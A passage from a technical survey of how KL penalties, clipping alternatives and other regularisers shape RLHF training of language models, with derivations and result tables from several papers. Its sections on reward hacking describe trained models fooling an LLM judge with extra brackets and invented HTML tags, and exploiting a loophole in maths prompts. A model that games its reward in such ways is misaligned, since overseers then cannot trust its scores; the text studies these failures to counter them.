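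Other evidence favours dropping the later terms. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue that in long reasoning traces each token should be penalised only for its own divergence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method with a penalty over whole responses, reached an average accuracy of 10.6%, against 31.2% for GRPO with its token-level penalty. WARP differs from GRPO in more than the penalty, so this is weak evidence about the penalty itself. But a sum over thousands of later tokens is bound to be noisy, and Shah and colleagues used short responses. It remains unclear whether this noise outweighs the benefit of keeping the later terms in long responses.

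### A moving reference and top-k KL

Zhang and Ba also replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's own weights, $\bar\theta\leftarrow m\bar\theta+(1-m)\theta$, with $m$ just below 1. They analysed the lag $\delta=\theta-\bar\theta$ while the reward gradient $g$ is roughly constant. Along a direction in which the KL divergence has curvature $c$, and with learning rate $\alpha$,

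$$\delta_{t+1}=(m-\alpha\beta c)\,\delta_t+\alpha g.$$

The lag settles if $\alpha\beta c<1+m$. Above that limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so a penalty that is too strong for the learning rate can itself destabilise training.

These equations also show how a moving reference changes the endpoint. Once the lag has settled, each step moves the policy by

$$\alpha g\;\frac{1-m}{1-m+\alpha\beta c}.$$

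A fixed reference has $m=1$, which makes this zero, so the policy stops where penalty and reward balance. With $m=0.99$ and $\alpha\beta c=0.01$, the policy keeps moving at half the speed it would have without a penalty, and the reference follows it. The policy can stop only where it equals its reference. The penalty has no gradient there, so the reward gradient must also be zero. The penalty therefore slows the policy but doesn't hold it at the tilted target.

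Occasionally resetting the reference has a similar effect. As with the rollout anchor, $k$ rounds with a reset after each amount to a single tilt at $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found experimentally that resets and a lower $\beta$ performed similarly on the training reward, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward, so the outcome evidently depends on how training reaches the target as well as on the target itself.

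The second change in *EMA Policy Gradient* reduces sampling noise. Computing the exact KL divergence at each position requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba instead compute the exact sum over the $k$ most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one extra sampled token. A correction term makes both the estimate and its gradient unbiased for any $k$. Adding the same term with the opposite sign moves probability from the top tokens to the others, which acts as an entropy bonus.

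On mathematics, the moving average raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. The search task separates the two changes:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference, K3 | 31.2% |
| Moving reference, K3 | 34.8% |
| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Moving reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3% |
| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL with entropy bonus | 42.5% |

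With $k=32$, the forward version scored 42.2% without the sampled remainder and 42.3% with it. Forward KL kept entropy higher than reverse KL for most of training, and the entropy bonus closed the gap between them. On this task, forward KL's advantage therefore seems to have come from the variety it preserved, which a developer can also get from an entropy bonus.

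## Training against a learned reward model

A reward model that has learned from human comparisons makes mistakes, and a perfectly stable run can converge on a target that favours them. Write the model's score as $\hat r=r+u$, where $r$ is the true reward (the human judgement that the score is meant to predict) and $u$ is the error. The tilted target becomes

$$\hat\pi^\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

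An error that is the same for every response cancels in the normalisation. But if two responses are equally good and one has a score 0.5 too high, the error multiplies that response's target probability relative to the other's by 1.6 at $\beta=1$ and by 148 at $\beta=0.1$.

Suppose that response C in the earlier example is worthless, but the reward model scores it 1.5, perhaps because it is long and confident. A and B keep their correct scores of 0 and 1. These are the exact targets:

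| β | Probability of C | Reward-model score | True reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.35 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.72 | 0.321 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.480 | 1.07 | 0.353 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.856 | 1.42 | 0.141 | 1.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 1.49 | 0.013 | 2.22 |

The score increases with each row of the table, while the true reward rises and then collapses. This is reward overoptimisation. A better optimiser would not help, because each row already shows the optimum of its objective.

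Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models. When they ran PPO against a proxy, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})},$$

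which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and only made the run settle earlier, much like stopping it early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses as having independent Gaussian true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that no policy can gain more than

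$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful budget thus grows with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variance. The tests selected or reweighted sampled responses, so they do not cover the errors that gradient training adds.

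### The best possible reward gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the reward gained at the tilted target. Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^\star$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Averaging this over the target's responses gives $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\log Z$. Averaging it over the reference's gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi^\star)+\beta\log Z$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

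$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\rm ref})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi^\star)\big].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the original three-response example at $\beta=1$, the reverse KL is 0.122 and the forward KL is 0.116. Their sum, 0.238, equals the gain in expected reward, which rises from 0.300 to 0.538. If the rewards are Gaussian under the reference, the two divergences are equal and the gain is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, the same square root as in the bound above.

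A second form of the result needs no samples from the target. For any reward $r'$, including one that training did not use, the gain is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\!\left(r',\;\frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{\hat Z}\right),$$

where $\hat Z$ is the partition function for the score $\hat r$. Training on $\hat r$ therefore raises the true reward only if, among the reference's own responses, the better ones tend to get larger weights. As $\beta$ falls, a few top-scoring responses dominate those weights, and the outcome depends on whether these few are any good.

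Developers can use this formula to estimate the best trade-off between reward and divergence before training anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did so for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to give safe answers. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were enough in most cases, though small values of $\beta$ needed more. PPO, GRPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, all fell well short of the estimated best trade-off at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search over settings. Best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to it. Much of what the trained methods lose therefore comes from failing to reach the target. But the comparison uses the reward model's score, so a method that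 came closer to the target would also reproduce more of the reward model's errors.

They describe the damage from reward error as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. Strictly, it is the weight $e^{u/\beta}$ that grows exponentially. If the true reward is bounded, the damage levels off, as in the table once C has nearly all the probability.

The same analysis covers ensembles, in which developers average the scores of $n$ reward models. If the models are independent draws from the same training process and all rewards are bounded, the true reward of the resulting target converges to what the average of infinitely many such models would give, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Averaging thus removes mistakes that differ from model to model but not those they share, which is a serious limitation when all of them start from the same pretrained network.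 The guarantee is also weak at low $\beta$, because its worst-case constant is $e^{2R/\beta}/\beta$ for scores between $-R$ and $R$. For $R=1$, this is about 7 at $\beta=1$ and about five billion at $\beta=0.1$. The paper includes no ensemble experiments.

### Penalising distance from both anchors

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the usual combination of a KL penalty towards the reference and clipping around the rollout policy becomes too restrictive. As the two anchor policies drift apart, fewer and fewer policies are close to both. They replace the clipping with a second penalty:

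$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]-\beta\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm old})\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the penalty that goes to the reference. The optimum for each round is the geometric mean derived earlier for two anchors,

$$\pi^\star\propto\pi_{\rm ref}^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\rm old}^{\,1-\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}.$$

They see this moving mixture as a better reference because it shifts towards good responses as training proceeds. The earlier derivation suggests a simpler interpretation, that training moves in small steps towards the target for a weak penalty. If the rewards were fixed and every round reached its optimum, the policy would settle at the ordinary tilted target with penalty strength $\alpha\beta$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, values from their ablations, that strength is 0.005.

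Their algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), avoids the policy gradient. It fits the model to the round's target by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi)$, which amounts to ordinary supervised training on the rollout policy's responses, each with its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm old}}\left[\min\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm old}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\alpha}e^{A(x,y)/\beta},\;w_{\max}\right)\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

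All the weights are positive, so the loss lowers a poor response's probability only by raising the probability of others. The cap $w_{\max}$, meant as a safeguard, worked best at 20. At $\beta=0.05$, and with the first factor near 1, a response reaches this cap once its advantage exceeds about 0.15 standard deviations. The loss then gives nearly all above-average responses the same weight and the rest very little, so it no longer follows the exponential target closely.

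In the main experiment, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter one during training. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.87% | 80.61% | 82.94% | 78.80% |
| GRPO | 83.03% | 86.93% | 85.50% | 85.15% |
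| DAR | 98.27% | 93.16% | 85.84% | 92.42% |

Most of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summarisation, and on harmlessness the difference is within the noise. With a newer base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR averaged 82.60% and GRPO 75.21%. DAR's lead was smaller with a conventional reward model. After a correction for length, DAR won 54.17% of comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GRPO won 50.50%.

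Two ablations help show what each part of the method contributes. When He and colleagues optimised the same two-anchor objective with a policy gradient, the reward collapsed during training, so much of the stability comes from the supervised loss. When they set $\alpha$ to 0, which removes the reference, training could still be stable, but the model wrote needlessly long responses and in 8% of cases never ended them. Their plots of reward against divergence are harder to interpret, because they show DAR's divergence from the moving mixture rather than from the starting model.

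### Replacing clipping with a quadratic penalty

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, keep only the rollout anchor but change how it acts. Total variation measures the probability mass that moves between two distributions, and for the next token it equals half the average of $|\rho-1|$ under the rollout policy. Keeping importance ratios near 1 therefore limits the mass moved. Their method, CFPO, adapts an algorithm that had worked in simulated environments and maximises

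$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $\rho$ is $A-|A|(\rho-1)/\varepsilon$. For an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, it compares with PPO's as follows:

| Ratio ρ | PPO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

CFPO's updates shrink as the ratio nears the boundary and, unlike clipping, move the ratio back if it crosses the boundary. The two methods are identical on the first step after sampling.

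For reasoning, Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, reusing each batch of responses for up to 16 passes. GRPO collapsed at 8 passes on the two smaller base models and at 16 on the largest. CFPO broke down only at 16 passes, and not at all on the 3-billion model. Where both were stable, they scored about the same on the MATH test set. On the easier GSM8K word problems, CFPO did worse with the 1.5- and 7-billion base models, which more often left answers unfinished or switched language than they did after GRPO training.

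The alignment experiment used a learned reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The baseline was RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, with PPO's clipping. Changing only the clipping to the quadratic penalty gave these results:

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | IFEval | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.52 | 5.22 | 59.59 | 0.603 |
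| RLOO | 18.17 | 7.25 | 47.00 | 0.531 |
| RLOO, no KL penalty | 16.39 | 8.15 | 44.12 | 0.505 |
| CFPO | 17.08 | 11.26 | 55.64 | 0.577 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 16.08 | 11.55 | 54.20 | 0.572 |

The raw win rates are similar, but RLOO's fall further after the correction for length. Its responses grew longer during training, while CFPO's did not. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required format, RLOO lost about 13 points and CFPO lost 4. On the average of six knowledge and reasoning tests, shown in the last column, RLOO lost 12% to 16% of the starting score and CFPO lost 4% to 5%.

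CFPO also raised the reward more slowly, and the experiment does not compare the two methods at equal distance from the starting model. Some of the benefit may come from changing the model less, so a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have helped RLOO too. Like any rollout anchor used alone, the quadratic penalty does not determine where training ends up, so after enough rounds a CFPO run without a reference penalty could still exploit the reward model's errors.

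### Regularisers aimed at reward hacking

Reward hacking is the exploitation of a flaw in the reward to score well without doing the task. A KL penalty discourages all movement from the reference, useful or not. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes penalising something more specific to hacking, on the theory that false rewards tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the response greatly changes the score. Its objective is

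$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The software estimates the gradient of the extra term by taking a small step along $\nabla J$, computing the gradient again on the same responses and comparing the two. In one setup this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. The extra term vanishes wherever $\nabla J=0$, so it leaves the stationary points of $J$ where they were and changes which of them training reaches.

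The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a true reward that varies smoothly, neither of which fits text well. The experiments are better evidence. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model against reference answers was 44.2% with no regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. A second experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model judging the answers. Accuracy on the test set was:

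| Regularisation | 0.5B, exact check | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, exact check | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the smaller model learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as it learned. The KL penalty helped with the fallible judge but not with the exact check, while the gradient penalty helped with both. The paper warns that the gradient penalty might fail, or even encourage hacking, if a false reward lay on a broad plateau instead of a sharp peak.

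A shortcut that works across many prompts need not be a sharp peak. That may have been the case in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole.

The remedy restricts the direction of updates. It first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised data and records how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition splits that change into directions ordered by size. During reward training, the method projects every gradient onto the top $K$ output directions, with more weight on the larger ones. It does this because the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in a clean run but rotated much more in a run where the model learned to hack the reward.

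| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser beyond a small KL penalty | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The peaks are close together, so the projection mainly preserved what the model had learned. It also had the advantage of using clean examples, which the other methods did not. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

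### Is KL too weak?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the divergence itself is at fault. KL grows only with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$, so moving a lot of probability onto a response that the reference almost never gives costs little. They add the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\rm ref}}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

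If a policy gives probability 0.5 to a response that the reference gives one in a million, that response contributes about 6.6 to the KL divergence and about 250,000 to the chi-squared. (CFPO's quadratic term is a penalty of the same form around the rollout policy, apart from the factor $|A|$.)

With half the chi-squared divergence added to the KL, both at strength $\beta$, the optimum satisfies

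$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\rm ref}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\rm ref}}=\frac{\hat r}{\beta}+\text{constant}.$$

For large ratios the first term dominates, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. In the example where the reward model overrates C, the true reward at $\beta=0.2$ is 0.47, compared with 0.14 with KL alone. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.40, compared with 0.01. The policy still concentrates its probability on C as $\beta$ approaches zero.

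Huang, Zhan and colleagues put the idea into practice as χPO, a one-line change to DPO. They prove that the amount of preference data χPO needs depends on how well the data covers the responses of one good policy, not those of every policy that training might reach. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and its relatives also overoptimise. Their win rates follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO, and penalising length did not fix the problem.

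Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain over-optimisation differently in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, usually sampled from the reference model, so its implicit KL penalty acts only on those responses and weakens as the policy moves away from them. On this view, the KL penalty may be adequate, but DPO fails to enforce it. To correct this, they multiply each pair's loss by the product of its two responses' importance ratios, and they cap that product.

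They tested both remedies on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In summarisation with a weak penalty ($\beta=0.01$), χPO was the only earlier method that resisted overoptimisation, which supports the theory. The results on dialogue and general instructions were mixed:

| Method | Anthropic-HH win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
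| DPO with importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

χPO beat DPO on only one of the three benchmarks, so the stronger penalty has a cost when overoptimisation is not the main problem. All these runs learned from fixed preference data. They leave open whether a chi-squared penalty towards the reference would help PPO or GRPO, which sample from the current policy and can apply the KL penalty where the policy actually is.

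## Matching a reward-weighted distribution: FlowRL and GFlowRL

A developer can also write down the target distribution and train the model to match it, instead of maximising a reward with a penalty. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, did this with GPT-2. They set conditions on the output, for example that every text is about sports and that half of the texts mention a woman. Their target was the distribution closest to the original model that satisfied all the conditions. Its probabilities are proportional to those of the original model times $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(y)}$, where $\phi(y)$ records which properties text $y$ has and $\lambda$ holds a weight for each. This is the tilted target again, with $\lambda\cdot\phi$ in place of $r/\beta$. A condition such as "half" applies to the whole set of outputs, so nobody can score a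 single text against it until the weights are known.

The early matching algorithms had noisy gradients. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) reduced the noise by borrowing the baseline from reinforcement learning. Korbak extended the matching approach to models that respond to a prompt. Each prompt then has its own partition function $Z(x)$, and FlowRL and GFlowRL differ mainly in how they estimate it.

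### The trajectory-balance loss

Both methods take their loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules step by step and aim to produce each one with probability proportional to a score. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced the loss. A molecule can come together in many different orders, so the general version includes a probability for each way of taking it apart. A language model writes text in only one order, which makes that factor 1. With the tilted target's weight as the score, the loss for one response is

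$$\mathcal L(y)=\Big(\underbrace{\log Z_\phi(x)+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)}_{\Delta(y)}\Big)^2.$$

The last two terms subtract the logarithm of the response's unnormalised target weight, $\pi_{\rm ref}e^{r/\beta}$. $Z_\phi(x)$ estimates the partition function. The residual $\Delta(y)$ is positive when the policy gives the response more probability than the target does, and negative when it gives less.

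If the residual is zero for every response, then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}.$$

The left side adds to one over all responses, so $Z_\phi(x)$ must equal the true partition function, and the policy is the tilted target.

The gradient of the loss is $2\Delta(y)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this is twice the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, whatever the value of $\log Z_\phi$. The estimate $\log Z_\phi$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it acts only as a baseline and its contribution averages to zero. This no longer holds when the samples come from an older policy. An estimate that is too high then makes every sampled response look overrepresented, and training lowers all their probabilities.

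Zero loss still implies that the model matches the tilted target when the samples come from another policy, provided that policy can produce every response. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) used this property to separate generation from training. Several processors generated responses continuously while another trained on the stored results. A 1-billion-parameter model improved from 40.3% to 54.6% on GSM8K word problems in 82 minutes on four GPUs. But the mathematics runs worked best when most samples were recent (95% in the main settings), and they became unstable when the final $\beta$ was around 0.003.

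### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the loss to long chains of reasoning. They argue that PPO and GRPO concentrate on the dominant way of earning reward and neglect other valid solutions. Their loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\rm FlowRL}=w\left(\log Z_\phi(x)+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}-b\,\hat r(x,y)\right)^2.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $b$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, although the paper calls it $\beta$. The reward $\hat r$ is the group-normalised reward that GRPO uses as its advantage. A small, randomly initialised three-layer network computes $\log Z_\phi$ from the average of the model's hidden vectors over the prompt, and is trained alongside the policy. Zhu and colleagues divide the log-ratio by $|y|$ because its gradient otherwise exploded on responses of up to 8,000 tokens. The weight $w$ is the importance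 ratio of the whole response, clipped to a range around 1 and treated as a constant.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on code. The mathematics columns in the table below show averages over six benchmarks. Apart from the Codeforces rating, all scores are percentages averaged over 16 responses per problem.

| Method | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ |
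|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.02 | 22.68 | 30.68 | 887 | 80.90 |
| PPO | 31.98 | 43.25 | 35.10 | 1403 | 82.32 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 38.34 | 32.75 | 1314 | 80.13 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 48.39 | 37.43 | 1549 | 83.28 |

Zhu and colleagues highlight gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, which are percentage-point differences on the 32-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, FlowRL led GRPO by about three points overall but trailed it by ten on AMC 2023, one of the six benchmarks. The GRPO baseline looks weak in places. GRPO training lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, from 27.0% to 19.0%.

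Removing the importance weight cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 35.63% to 26.71%. With the usual clipping range of about 0.2, this weight stays between about 0.8 and 1.2, so a nine-point drop is surprisingly large and may partly reflect chance differences between runs.

### How dividing by length changes the target

The proof that zero loss gives the tilted target does not cover FlowRL's loss, because of the factor $1/|y|$. Setting the new residual to zero, and writing $c$ for $\log Z_\phi(x)$ and $r$ for whichever reward the loss uses, gives

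$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{|y|\,(b\,r(x,y)-c)}.$$

If all responses have the same length $L$, the factor $e^{-Lc}$ is constant and cancels in normalisation, leaving a tilted target with $Lb$ in place of $b$. FlowRL uses $b=15$, so for responses of 1,000 tokens the reward is multiplied by 15,000 in the exponent, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a strength of about 0.00007. This target gives practically all its probability to the highest-reward responses.

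When lengths differ, $e^{-|y|c}$ is no longer a common constant. In the running example with responses A, B and C, suppose that C has two tokens and the others have one. Solving for the $c$ that makes the probabilities add to one gives the following targets:

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target, b = 1 | 0.462 | 0.359 | 0.179 |
| Divided by length, b = 1 | 0.416 | 0.323 | 0.261 |
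| Ordinary target, b = 2 | 0.240 | 0.507 | 0.253 |
| Divided by length, b = 2 | 0.191 | 0.403 | 0.406 |
| Ordinary target, large b | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Divided by length, large b | 0 | 0.463 | 0.537 |

Dividing by length moves probability to the longer of the two correct responses until C overtakes B.

With pass-or-fail rewards and a large $b$, wrong responses get almost no probability, and each correct response has its reference probability multiplied by $v^{|y|}$, where $v > 1$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference solves the prompt with probability $p$, and most of its correct responses have a similar length. Then $v^{|y|}$ is about $1/p$ for a correct response of that length and about $1/p^2$ for one twice as long. If $p = 0.1$, the longer response becomes roughly ten times more likely relative to the others than it was under the reference. If $p$ is close to 1,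 the distortion is negligible.

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive the same length-dependent formula for their own method. They consider the effect mild because response lengths vary only modestly within a group on reasoning benchmarks. By the estimate above, the effect depends on the success rate as well as the spread in lengths, and it is strongest on hard prompts.

### The case against the learned partition function

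Liu and colleagues argue that the small network cannot learn $\log Z$ in time, because it starts from random weights and gets only a few hundred updates, while the policy already has billions of well-trained weights. To test this, they replaced the network's output with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match its outputs in an ordinary FlowRL run. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the noise version averaged 36.19%, against 35.61% with the learned function.

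Although the averages were equal, the noise version scored eight points higher on AMC 2023 and five points lower on Minerva. The result did not hold on the 32-billion-parameter model, where the noise version scored lower, at 44.73% against 48.39%.

The form of the loss may explain why noise did so little harm. On the policy's own samples, $\log Z_\phi$ acts as a baseline, and FlowRL hardly needs another because its rewards already average zero within each group. If two of eight responses are correct, $b\hat r$ is about 26 for each correct one and −8.7 for each wrong one, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 is small by comparison. Because the loss divides by length, the baseline's contribution to the gradient does not quite average to zero: $\nabla\log\pi/|y|$ averages to the gradient of the expected value of $1/|y|$. A positive $\log Z_\phi$ therefore pushes the policy slightly towards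 longer responses. The experiment shows that FlowRL does not depend on an accurate partition function, but not that an accurate one would be useless to other methods.

Their other evidence concerns stability. In a public log of one FlowRL run, the median gradient norm was about 1,100, and 55 of the 421 steps had norms above one million. The mean norm was 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL. Training software commonly scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds 1, so a spike need not cause a large step, but the responses that produced the spike then determine almost the whole update.

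Liu and colleagues attribute these spikes to the learned function. However, an output of ordinary size, like the noise they matched to it, could not multiply the policy's gradient a thousandfold. Rare extreme outputs, or the gradients of the network's own weights, are more likely causes. The gradient norms of the noise version would have helped to settle this, but the paper does not report them.

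### GFlowRL step by step

GFlowRL removes the network and estimates $\log Z$ from the group of responses that the rollout policy has already written. Each response implies a value for $\log Z$, namely the one that would make its residual zero, and the method averages these over the $G$ responses:

$$\hat{\mathcal Z}(x)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\left(b\,r(x,y_i)-\log\frac{\pi_{\rm old}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i\mid x)}\right).$$

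Bartoldson and colleagues had already used a group average in this way, with 20 responses per prompt. The average has expected value $\log Z(x)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm old}\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, so it is too low until the policy reaches the target. At the start of the three-response example with $b=1$, the average is 0.30 while the true $\log Z$ is 0.42. The residuals for A, B and C are then 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, which are the ordinary advantages with their signs reversed. The first update therefore differs only in scale from that of reward maximisation with an average-reward baseline.

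Next, GFlowRL computes how far each response was from its target when the rollout policy wrote it. Liu and colleagues call this the flow gap:

$$g_i=\hat{\mathcal Z}(x)+\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\frac{\pi_{\rm old}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i\mid x)}-b\,r(x,y_i).$$

The published formulas for the average and the gap are inconsistent. The average uses the log-ratio of the whole response, while the gap uses the log-ratio per token, so the gaps do not average to zero once the policy differs from the reference. The proof that the tilted target is the method's fixed point assumes no division by length, in which case the formulas agree. Dividing by length in the average too would remove the discrepancy.

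The method then clips the gap to the range from $-\epsilon_{\rm low}$ to $\epsilon_{\rm high}$, with $\epsilon_{\rm low}<\epsilon_{\rm high}$, so that one extreme response cannot dominate the update. Writing $\tilde g_i$ for the clipped gap, the loss is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G w_i\left(\tilde g_i+\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm old}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2,\qquad w_i=\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm old}(y_i\mid x)},\,1+\epsilon\right).$$

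The importance weight $w_i$ has a cap but no lower limit, so a response counts for less if the policy has since become less likely to produce it. All gaps are zero at the target, so the clip does not move that fixed point.

In the equations, the clip restricts increases in probability more than decreases, because a correct response to which the policy gives too little probability has a negative gap, and negative gaps have the tighter bound. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite effect, saying that the uneven bounds let training raise the probability of rare correct solutions more strongly than it lowers the probability of others.

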